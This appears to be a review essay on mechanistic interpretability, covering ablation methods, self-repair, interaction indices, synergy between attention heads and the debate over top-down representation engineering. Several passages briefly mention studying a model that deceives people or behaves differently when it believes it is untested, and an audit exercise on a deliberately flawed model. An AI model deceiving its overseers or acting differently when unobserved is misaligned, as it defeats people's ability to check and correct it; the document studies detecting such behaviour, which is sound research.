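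The same model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE. Its prediction is the sum of contributions from three paths, each of which gives its highest score to a different wrong token. The feed-forward path, for example, would produce "ACETYLCHOLINATION". The right token, "E", has the highest total because all three paths give it a fairly high score. Anyone who studied the paths one at a time would predict the wrong ending, even though these final contributions simply add up.

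The model has about 331 million weights when it is written as direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the 70% with the least effect on its output raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. That still leaves about 50 million weights, roughly 17 times the model's parameter count. In a random sample, 48% of the weights improved the predictions on average, though the evidence for many of them was weak. An estimated 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the benefit, but even that is about 8 million weights in a model with one layer.

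### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Interference makes it risky to read a feature's role directly from the weights, but testing the result reduces the risk. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, did this for features in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They calculated which input tokens would activate a feature, which output tokens it would promote, and how it would affect the queries and keys in the next attention layer. They used neither example texts nor a language model to find these roles.

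In the Gemma models, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent set of tokens, such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". The exact share depends on the cut-offs chosen, but the pattern across layers was fairly stable. These features were common in the first and last layers and rarer in the middle, while features' influence on attention peaked in the middle layers. In Llama, many early features detected input tokens and many late ones promoted output tokens.

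Other features seem to mainly direct attention. Some make a position attend to other positions where a small set of features is active, and others make a position draw attention from many queries. A label based on example texts would not reveal this role. In Gemma, the features that promote clear sets of tokens were usually less involved in attention, so the features that are easiest to label may not be the ones that contribute most to routing information.

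Ablations supported these findings. Removing a feature that promoted a set of tokens typically changed the score of its main token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while removing a comparable feature without such a set changed the score by at most 0.13. Removing a feature that directed queries had a median effect on attention at least 43 times that of removing a matched feature.

These tests used the prompts on which each feature was most active, so a feature's usual effect may be smaller. The method also covers only one feature at a time and, for attention, only the next layer. Its scores for attention cover every pair of features, including pairs that may never occur together in real text, so interference could affect some scores. The result is a better description of what single parts do, which includes controlling interactions, but it doesn't show which combinations occur on a given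 prompt.

### Separating the model's interactions from the tools' flaws

Comparing different tools on the same model helps show which difficulties come from the tools. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with one that handles each layer separately. For an analogy about Copenhagen and its country, the single-layer version produced seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version represented them all with features in the first layer. Overall, paths averaged 3.7 steps with the single-layer version and 2.3 with the cross-layer version. The extra steps may be an artefact of the single-layer version. But the model may really strengthen the Copenhagen signal layer by layer, in which case the cross-layer version leaves out real steps.

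Like sparse autoencoders, transcoders split features more finely as they grow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. The model may have one mechanism for saying "during" that the transcoder divides among several features, even though comparing the twelve graphs might suggest that it has many mechanisms.

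Before Claude 3.5 Haiku starts the second line of a rhyming couplet, it can activate features for a word that could end that line, such as "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the words, and it is impossible to tell which.

The interactions in attention are built into the model, because every transformer multiplies queries by keys. Anthropic chose to leave this step out of its first graphs, but any tool that includes it has to deal with pairs of features. Better features could reduce the number of pairs that matter, but they could not turn the multiplication into a sum. The thresholds inside feed-forward layers are also part of the model, although how often two features affect the same threshold depends on how researchers define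 the features.

Interference weights come partly from the model and partly from how researchers describe it. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is in the model, and it links two tokens, so a bad transcoder can't be the cause. But most of the 331 million weights exist only because the researchers wrote out every possible connection between their chosen units. Turner, Wu and Batson doubt that selecting weights better would make the description much shorter. They think better units might, for instance if the model sorts tokens into languages or parts of speech and one connection between two such groups could replace thousands between individual tokens.

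## What removing parts and measuring interactions has shown

An attribution graph estimates what each feature contributed on one run of a model. Researchers find out what the model would have done without a part by removing it and running the model again. They can also remove two parts separately and then together to test directly whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

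### What to put in place of a removed part

Researchers can't simply take a part out of a network, because the later layers need some number from it for their own calculations. Ablation therefore means overwriting the part's activation with another value. There are three common choices:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a set of reference texts.
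- Resample ablation uses the activation that the part had on another text, picked at random.

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling can give very different results. Suppose a head outputs 10 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 12 when it is plural. A later layer subtracts 11 and adds the result to the score for a plural verb, so in a sentence with a plural subject the head raises that score by 1. Zero ablation changes this contribution to −11, so the head's effect appears to be 12. If half the reference texts have plural subjects, mean ablation changes the contribution to 0, and the effect appears to be 1. With resampling, the effect appears to be 2 if the replacement text has a singular subject and 0 if it has a plural one.

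Zero ablation sets activations to 0, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that 0 has no special meaning as an activation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) criticizes the method because it can take the model far from its usual activations. Even zeroing a head that is irrelevant to a task can disturb later parts that the task depends on. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that, for this reason, circuits needed more parts under zero ablation than under mean ablation. Drori found the opposite in weight-sparse models, so the error isn't always in the same direction.

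Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference texts. This helps isolate one task, but it can hide parts that do the same thing in every text. If all the reference texts in the example had plural subjects, the average would be 12 and the head would seem to do nothing. Resampling has a similar problem if the replacement texts are too alike. Swapping activations between prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden will find parts that distinguish them, but not parts that recognise both as political leaders. A mean can also be a value that never occurs, like the 11 in the example, and later non-linear parts may respond to it in unusual ways.

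Resampling always inserts a value that the part produces on some text, though perhaps never together with the other activations in the current text. It also brings in information from the other text, so results vary and researchers must average over many replacements. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead tests replacing the activation with a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible.

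According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), researchers often don't state the replacement value, the reference texts or the measure of damage they use. The paper cites work by Makelov and others in which replacing part of an activation changed a model's behaviour by switching on a normally dormant pathway. An intervention can therefore have a large effect without revealing how the model usually works.

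### Redundant parts and parts that need each other

Suppose two attention heads promote the right answer. The answer scores 4 with both heads, 3.8 with either one alone, and 0 with neither. Removing one head lowers the score by only 0.2, so the two single removals add up to 0.4, but removing both heads together lowers the score by 4. The interaction is 4 − 3.8 − 3.8 + 0 = −3.6.

The opposite of this redundancy is synergy, where neither head works alone. For example, one head might mark the word to copy and the other might copy the marked word. Removing either head then causes the full 4-point drop, and adding the two drops gives 8 points, twice what the heads contribute together.

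| Relation between the heads | Score with both | Score with one | Score with neither | Sum of single removals | Joint removal | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Redundant | 4 | 3.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 4 | −3.6 |
| Synergistic | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

In every row, the effects of removing each part alone add up to the effect of removing the parts together plus the interaction. The sum of the single-removal effects therefore understates the joint effect of redundant parts and overstates that of synergistic parts.

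Redundancy also explains why two common experiments, restoring a part and removing it, can seem to contradict each other. Restoring one head when both are missing raises the score from 0 to 3.8, so that head looks essential, yet removing it when both are present lowers the score by only 0.2. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that inserting one part's activation can be enough to change the output even when removing any single part would not change it.

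The interaction of −3.6 is large but not hard to understand, because "either head is enough" describes it almost completely. Someone who looked at what each head attends to and copies would probably also notice that the two heads do the same job. Removing one part at a time is a poor way to find redundant parts, but there are other ways to study single parts.

### How later layers make up for a missing part

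After an ablation in a language model, later parts often change what they do and partly compensate for the loss. This is called self-repair. Wang and colleagues found it in the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences about Mary and John. When they removed the heads that copy the right name, later "backup" heads copied it instead. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network.

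*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what it adds to the score of the model's top answer when everything else stays the same. Its total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and later layers respond. They used resample ablation with 15 replacement prompts.

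For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer can also harm the layers that depend on it. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the top answer, and they lowered it by less after the removal.

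In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The layers' direct contributions add up to the intact model's score, apart from a normalisation step, but a middle attention layer's direct contribution overestimates the damage from removing it by a factor of about three. The compensation was also quite predictable, most of all at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in the changes to later layers' contributions. This model had no dropout in training, so dropout can't be the only cause of self-repair.

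Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They measured self-repair as a head's direct effect on the right answer's score minus the drop in that score when the head is removed. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the score drops by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, but it was rarely complete. It varied greatly from one token to the next, and removing a head sometimes raised the right answer's score.

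Some of this repair comes from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size before the model computes its scores. If a head's output points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. The effect can be large even if the stream shrinks only slightly. Suppose the right answer scores 15 points, 0.5 of them from the head. If the remaining activations grow by 2%, the new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so removing the head lowers the score by only 0.21 points.

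Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, but they sometimes describe this as a share of the head's direct effect and sometimes as a share of the repair. They treat the figure as rough. In one head they examined closely, zero ablation shrank the residual stream on every token tested, while resampling shrank it on 91% of tokens.

Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what a head adds. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If researchers remove the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by only 0.3. The interaction between the two is 0.3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.7.

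A few neurons often account for much of this repair. For one head in Llama-7B, on over 40% of the tokens tested, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. But the neurons involved vary from token to token. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important for the repair on more than 16% of tokens. Researchers would therefore have to work out which parts compensate for which on each kind of text.

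"Backup" is also a misleading name for some of these parts, because the backup heads in GPT-2 copy names in other texts even when nothing has been removed. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can do the same task, and that the earliest one leaves a signal in the residual stream that the task is done. If that signal is missing, a later head may do the task instead. They also note that induction heads, which continue repeated text, don't seem to have backups.

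### Corrections in a model that nobody has altered

Some self-repair may be a side effect of the experiment, because a model never runs with a head missing unless a researcher removes it. The part due to normalisation looks like such a side effect. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides useful evidence because it compares what adjacent layers add to the residual stream in ordinary runs.

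In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between the contributions of adjacent layers was about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally large, this means the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one, and most of what it adds points in other directions. Contributions of layers further apart did not usually oppose each other.

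The corrections were absent early in OLMo 7B's training and had begun to appear by the time training was 21% complete, so the model learns them. When the researchers made one layer's contribution stronger or weaker, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, which shows that the correction depends on the earlier layer. A feature found in one layer's output may therefore be partly gone after the next layer, so a description of the first layer alone can overstate what the feature does.

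These corrections don't explain all self-repair, however. Patrawala and colleagues did not find them in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues first saw backup heads.

### Removing and swapping whole layers

Models can also lose a whole layer and still predict text well. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that removing any single layer except the first barely affected how well a model predicted text. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, except that changing the first layer ruined their predictions.

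In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the layers' operations can happen in either order, which would be surprising if each layer relied heavily on the one just before it. This does not necessarily conflict with the corrections between adjacent layers that Patrawala and colleagues found, because they found none in GPT-2 and did not test Pythia.

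In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed many layers at once from models with up to 70 billion parameters. They deleted the block of layers whose output was most similar to its input and usually trained the rest of the model a little further. They then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. As they removed more layers, accuracy stayed nearly flat at first and then fell sharply to the level of guessing. The fall came after they removed about 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models.

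Removing layers hurt the model's performance sooner on other tests. Its error in predicting the next token rose steadily with the number of missing layers. Its scores on school mathematics problems and on a test of common-sense reasoning fell as soon as the researchers removed any layers. So the model could do without its deeper layers when recalling facts in a multiple-choice test, but not on every task.

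Models differ widely in how many layers they can lose. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) skipped layers one after another in eight models. Models that used their depth less effectively, by the paper's own measure, tolerated more missing layers. The comparison was exploratory, and eight models are too few to establish a general rule.

A model can survive the loss of whole layers without having any redundancy, so this robustness doesn't show that studying single parts reveals little. Suppose each of 80 layers adds 0.05 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 4, and the best wrong answer always scores 2. Removing one layer lowers the right answer's score by about 1%. The model keeps answering correctly until 40 layers are gone, and then it suddenly fails. Accuracy stays flat and then falls sharply, as it does on MMLU, even though the layers' contributions simply add up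 and each one is easy to state.

Real layers are not independent like this, as Gromov and colleagues point out. They think that deleting a block works when the block changes the residual stream only slightly. Still, a small drop in performance after a removal can mean that the part did little, that another part did the same job, that later parts compensated, or that the test didn't require it. Similarly, many transistors in the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied seemed dispensable when disabled one at a time, even though engineers can explain the chip piece by piece.

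### An index for groups of any size

To find out whether three or more parts have a joint effect beyond that of every smaller group, researchers use a more general index. For a group S, it is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where v(T) is the output when only the parts in T are in place, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of parts in the two groups. It is known as the Harsanyi dividend and comes from game theory. For two parts it is the interaction formula used so far. For three parts it is

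v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(none).

For a group of three parts, the interaction index is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting the three separate effects and the three pairwise interactions. Adding up the index for every group, including the empty one, gives exactly the full output. But n parts form 2ⁿ groups, or about a million for 20 parts.

A system with many non-zero indices can still be easy to describe. Suppose an answer scores 4 if at least one of three heads is in place and 0 otherwise. Each head has an index of 4, each pair has −4 and the triple has 4, and these add up to 12 − 12 + 4 = 4. With ten such heads, all 1,023 groups have an index of 4 or −4, even though the rule is still that any one head is enough.

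Researchers can instead start with all ten heads in place and let v be the damage from removing a group. Only removing all ten does any damage, so one index is 4 and the other 1,022 are 0. The number of interactions in this system therefore depends on the starting point.

### Interactions between words

Most work with this index concerns interactions between inputs, such as the words in a prompt, rather than parts of the network. For example, if "good" raises a review's score by 2, "not" alone has no effect, and "not good" lowers it by 2, the interaction between the words is −2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −4.

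Quanshi Zhang's research group argues that trained networks use only a few such interactions on any one input. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) reports that a few of the possible groups of inputs interacted strongly and that most of the others had interactions close to zero. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) sets out to prove that well-trained networks usually behave this way, so that a short list of interactions can reproduce a network's output with little error.

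The small number of interactions may depend on what researchers count as an input. In one example, a network recognised three-dimensional objects from thousands of points, and they treated all the points in each meaningful part of an object as one input. This left few enough combinations of inputs to test, but people had already decided how to group the points.

Long texts need a faster method. According to *SPEX* (2025), earlier methods for finding interactions could handle only about 20 inputs. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that few interactions matter and using techniques from error-correcting codes to find them. It hides different sets of words, records how the model's output changes and fits a formula that predicts the output for any set. On long inputs, a formula with interactions predicted the output up to 20% better than one that only added up the effects of single inputs.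 If that is a relative improvement, the additive formula scored at least 83% as high as the one with interactions. The three sets of test questions also require a model to combine inputs, so they should be hard for an additive formula.

SPEX can need tens of thousands of runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this by a factor of ten, again with about a 20% advantage over additive accounts. It relies on the finding that when a larger group of words interacts, smaller groups within it usually interact too, so pairs are a good place to start looking for triples. But such a search could miss a rule that needs three words at once, because none of its pairs would have any effect.

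These results are encouraging for explaining an answer by pointing to words in the prompt, but they are much weaker evidence about the inside of the network. In the exclusive-or network, the interaction between the inputs was −2, but the interaction between the hidden neurons was 0 because their outputs were added together. Conversely, if the two redundant heads both respond to the same single word, the interaction between the heads is −3.6, even though there is no other word for that word to interact with.

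### Synergy between attention heads

Some researchers use information theory to study interactions between internal parts without removing them. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain how to divide the information that two sources carry about a target into redundant information, which both carry, unique information, which only one carries, and synergistic information, which is available only from the two together. For example, if the inputs to exclusive or are random, neither one alone gives any information about the output, but the two together determine it, so the synergy is one bit. If two heads carry identical signals, all their information is redundant.

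Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, studied attention heads in several open models, including Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. As each model wrote answers of 100 tokens, they recorded the size of every head's output at each token. For every pair of heads, they measured how well the current sizes predicted the next ones, and how much of this predictive information was redundant or synergistic. Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. In the one model they followed through training, this pattern was absent at the start and developed gradually.

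Removing the most synergistic heads first changed the models' output more than removing heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to redundant heads did the least harm. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found middle layers dispensable because their tests didn't require the model to combine much information. This fits Gromov and colleagues' finding that their smaller models did well on general knowledge but poorly on mathematics.

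However, these ablations do not test for interaction directly, because the researchers compared different groups of heads and did not check whether removing heads together does more damage than the sum of removing each one alone. Removing the synergistic heads together may do more damage only because each one contributes more. The size of a head's output is also a crude measure, since a head that copies "Mary" and one that copies "John" could produce outputs of the same size.

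Defining synergy is also a problem, because the equations leave one quantity free and researchers have to choose a rule for redundancy. Riedl and Rosas note that some of the properties people want from such a rule are incompatible. One common rule sets the redundancy equal to the information from the less informative source. Suppose the sources are two separate coin tosses and the target is the pair of results. Each coin gives one bit and together they give two, so all the information should be unique, but under this rule one bit is redundant and one is synergistic. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe a closely related rule that gives the same answer here. They found that the pattern develops during training, so it is unlikely to be only an artefact of the rule, but the amount of synergy is hard to interpret. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also ranks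 heads by synergy minus redundancy, so its ranking may have the same problem.

The measurements cover only pairs of heads, so they can't show whether larger groups matter. According to Riedl and Rosas, the full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) measured groups of three heads in BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model, using a version of the Harsanyi dividend. Every triple had a negative value, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy.

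But the sample seems to have been too small. Bouchaffra recorded which tokens each head attended to most on 500 examples. If a head's pattern is different on every example, its entropy, a measure of how varied the patterns are, is ln 500, or about 6.215. The joint entropy of any group of such heads is also 6.215, so each pair appears to share 6.215 units of information and each triple gets −6.215, whatever the heads are doing. The values reported for pairs of heads in BERT's first layer are almost all 6.215. Researchers would need far more examples, or a simpler description of where each head attends, to tell real redundancy from this effect.

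## The case for describing the whole network instead of its parts

Nobody can measure the interactions in every group of parts, even in a small network. Some researchers would rather work from the top down, starting with the behaviour of the whole network or with patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue for this in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Their argument has four steps:

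1. Neural networks are complex systems, with countless weak, non-linear connections between huge numbers of components.
2. Scientists study such systems through higher-level properties. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.
3. No description that a person could grasp can capture terabytes of weights, and shortening it loses the edge cases, where risks often arise.
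4. Over a decade of work on mechanistic interpretability has produced almost nothing that lasted.

They conclude that the field should receive fewer resources and recommend representation engineering instead. They have an interest in that method, since they mention using it in the essay. The first step matters little to the argument, because the other three would be just as strong or weak if people called networks complicated instead of complex.

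### What the laws of a network's weather would be

Meteorologists can ignore molecules because temperature, pressure and wind follow equations of their own. A similar theory of a trained network would need a way to summarize the network's detailed state in fewer quantities and a rule for how those quantities change.

Scaling laws are probably the closest candidates for a description of the whole network. They predict a language model's average error from its size, its training data and the computing power used in training. But the average error is little help in predicting what a model does with a particular text. Suppose half of the test texts are in French and half are computer code. A model with an error of 1 on French and 3 on code has the same average as a model with an error of 3 on French and 1 on code.

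*The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post from 2022, quotes the ecologist Beckage and colleagues on when averaging works. They say that the mix of species in a forest is roughly predictable, but perhaps not which species will fill a particular gap in the canopy. They suspect that most ecosystems depend too much on local interactions for the averaging that works for a gas. Many questions about the safety of a language model are like predicting which species will fill the gap, because they concern how the model will respond to one unusual request.

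Weather forecasting is also less top-down than the analogy implies. Forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how each box affects its neighbours, using equations derived by applying ordinary mechanics to small volumes of air. Forecasters therefore study parts and their interactions, but their parts are much larger than molecules. Interpretability researchers made a similar change when they turned from neurons to features and circuits. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare mechanistic interpretability to explaining an organism from its subatomic particles, but that comparison would be fairer for research on single weights.

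### Whether compression is a problem only for mechanisms

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that an explanation of less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, could capture a terabyte-sized model, which is more than a billion times larger. If one could, they say, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could recognise a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago.

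This is a good argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but an explanation of one mechanism can be short. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes a circuit for detecting curves that Olah and colleagues found in an image classifier. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe what they do. Simple edge detectors combine into detectors for lines and early curves, which combine into detectors for full curves. The description can be short partly because many neurons do the same thing at different angles. To check the description, one of the researchers set the weights of a new circuit by hand to follow it, and the new circuit responded to images much as the original did.

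A large model might contain a great many mechanisms like the curve circuit. A full account of them could be enormously long, but someone with a question about one behaviour would need only a few pages of it. The curve circuit doesn't show that such an account is possible, because the rest of a model may not divide into parts so neatly.

The compression argument also applies to high-level summaries, perhaps more strongly. A direction in a large model's activations might consist of 10,000 two-byte numbers, or 20 kilobytes, which is a fifty-millionth of a terabyte. If a model answers a million requests a day, a summary that correctly predicts 99.9% of its responses will be wrong about 1,000 of them. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that such cases matter for safety, but this is a reason not to rely on any short description, whether of circuits or of general tendencies.

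Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also treat explanation as a kind of compression, though they note that compressing a file doesn't obviously make it easier to understand. In their view, people always interpret a network at some chosen level of precision. Someone who wants to steer a model may need less precision than someone who wants a guarantee about it. The number of edge cases an explanation can leave out therefore depends on its purpose.

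They also discuss a more serious obstacle, which is that a network might rely on "alien concepts" that people could not understand even with good explanations and tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a conjecture that such concepts are rare or unimportant, and offer no argument for it. Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore right that mechanistic interpretability assumes something nobody has proved. Top-down methods face a similar problem when they look for human concepts such as honesty.

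### Computational irreducibility

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find out its later state without going through the steps in between. The Earth's orbit is reducible, because astronomers can calculate its position far in the future without simulating every moment in between. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that an advanced AI system acting in a complicated environment will plausibly be irreducible. The most efficient way to predict its behavior would then be to run it in that environment. Simplified models could still make reliable but limited predictions, such as whether some tendency will increase or decrease.

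Irreducibility is not the same as sensitivity to small changes. The logistic map, the one-line formula from population biology, is extremely sensitive, but there is a shortcut to the value after n steps:

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ · arcsin √x₀).

For a starting value of 0.51 and n = 10, this gives 0.530, the same result as computing all ten steps. So evidence that a network is sensitive doesn't show that it is irreducible.

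Some networks have a shortcut for predicting their outputs. For a transformer that has learned addition modulo 113, the shortcut is to add the two numbers and take the remainder. A large language model probably has no shortcut that gives all its exact outputs. But researchers usually study a model's insides to learn things such as whether it would behave differently if it could tell that nobody was testing it. They rarely do so just to avoid running the model.

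A commenter on the post made this point with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Another commenter added that people predict each other quite well from goals, habits and knowledge. The post's author agreed, but replied that a simplified model based on internal data might not hold in a new environment. A third commenter answered that almost no science can guarantee that its models will hold in new environments, but some, such as chemistry, still predict new cases well.

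Beckage and colleagues also say that people can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight, even if they couldn't have predicted it. Attribution graphs also explain a model in hindsight, because researchers run the model first and then trace what happened. This kind of explanation could work even if language models are irreducible.

The post's main cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion effort to simulate the brain from its neurons up, which the author regards as a failure. Hendrycks and Hiscott similarly compare networks to people who can't explain why they chose one parking space over another. But researchers don't have to rely on a network's own account of its decisions. Kästner and Crook point out that researchers know all of a network's weights and training data, and can repeat any experiment exactly. The post's author expects these advantages to speed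 up progress only moderately. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from irreducibility.

### The track record

Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of disappointments includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's decision. A 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced the values in some of the network's layers with random ones. This is a serious flaw, but it is weak evidence against research on circuits, because saliency maps don't describe internal mechanisms. The neuron in BERT with a misleading pattern and the partial explanation of Chinchilla's multiple-choice circuit are better examples, as are sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

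Even so, calling the returns "roughly nonexistent" seems too strong. The circuit for curves passed a demanding test, and replacing Claude 3.5 Haiku's Texas features with its California features made it name California's capital. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that single components reveal little, because models keep working when researchers remove whole layers. But that robustness could also come from many small contributions that simply add up.

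Amodei had made the opposite case a month earlier in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. As the head of Anthropic, he has a commercial interest in the subject. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive, and would "bet strongly" on having one within five to ten years. His best practical evidence is an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams looked for it. Several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can be useful, although those teams might have succeeded without them.

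Amodei also admits that a complete list of a model's concepts and circuits would not automatically be useful. The list is also far from complete. Anthropic had found roughly 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thinks that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that a real MRI scan shows blood flow in regions of the brain and can't follow thoughts neuron by neuron, and that the MRI comparison therefore favours their own approach.

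### Combining methods and levels

Kästner and Crook wrote before this exchange but answer some of the same objections. They recommend studying networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers would look for patterns, divide a function into smaller ones, find the parts responsible for each, test those parts by intervening on them, and try to rebuild the mechanism. The aim is to explain how the parts work together across the whole system.

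CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label with the word "phone" on it. A saliency map could have highlighted the label, but it wouldn't have explained why the label outweighed the apple. Researchers found that CLIP has neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and similar mistakes easier to predict.

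Kästner and Crook answer the objection from complexity by arguing that researchers need to find patterns, not inspect every parameter, and that the same pattern can recur many times. They think a network can be more or less decomposable, and that only experiments can show how much. But their main example of success, the curve circuit, is small. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 3.5 million times as many parameters.

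He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) borrow a framework from neuroscience to connect the top-down and bottom-up approaches. David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels of analysis: what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. For example, a cash register computes sums. Its algorithm may be to add decimal digits and carry, and its parts may be gears or electronic chips.

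To study deception in a language model, a researcher could ask when the model deceives people, how it represents the truth and its intention to deceive, and which attention heads or layers are involved. An answer to one of these questions can narrow the search for answers to the others. For example, if a model deceives people only when it expects to gain something, researchers can look for a part that represents the expected gain.

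The framework helps organise research but doesn't show that the answers will be simple. It is also easier to apply to a cash register than to a language model, because the cash register's designers decided that it should add. Developers train a language model to predict text, but that objective doesn't specify all the tasks the model learns.

He and colleagues argue that some rules are visible only at a higher level, such as the rule that birds in a flock steer towards the average heading of their neighbours. But this rule describes how each bird responds to others, so someone might find it by studying a few birds together, though not by studying one alone. The example is therefore a better argument for studying interactions than for ignoring parts.

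### How representation engineering works

*Representation Engineering* (2023) introduced the top-down method that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Its basic unit is a representation, a pattern of activity across many neurons. To find a representation of honesty, for instance, researchers can run a model on pairs of prompts that are as similar as possible except that one calls for an honest answer and the other for a dishonest one. They then subtract the activations for one prompt from those for the other.

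Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers:

| Pair | Honest | Dishonest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (5, 1) | (3, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 4) | (0, 5) | (2, −1) |

The average difference is (2, 0), so honesty seems to correspond to the first number. Subtracting within each pair removes most of what the two prompts have in common, and averaging reduces the remaining noise. *Representation Engineering* uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most.

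Researchers can then read how strongly the representation is present by taking the dot product of new activations with the direction. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction v to its activations h:

new h = h + α · v,

where α sets the strength. None of this requires knowing how the model computes honesty or what later layers do with it.

The method has predictable weaknesses. If the honest examples are also more polite, the direction will partly represent politeness. Steering also affects every representation whose direction overlaps with v. If v and another direction u both have length 1 and a dot product of 0.2, steering with α = 10 raises the reading along u by 2. If that pushes a later neuron over its threshold, the model's behavior may change in ways unrelated to honesty. Steering with sparse autoencoder features has also had side effects, such as broken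 grammar at high strengths.

Hendrycks and Hiscott report using representation engineering to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks, remove dangerous knowledge from them, and edit their values. They give no success rates for these uses, although they judge other methods largely by those methods' failures.
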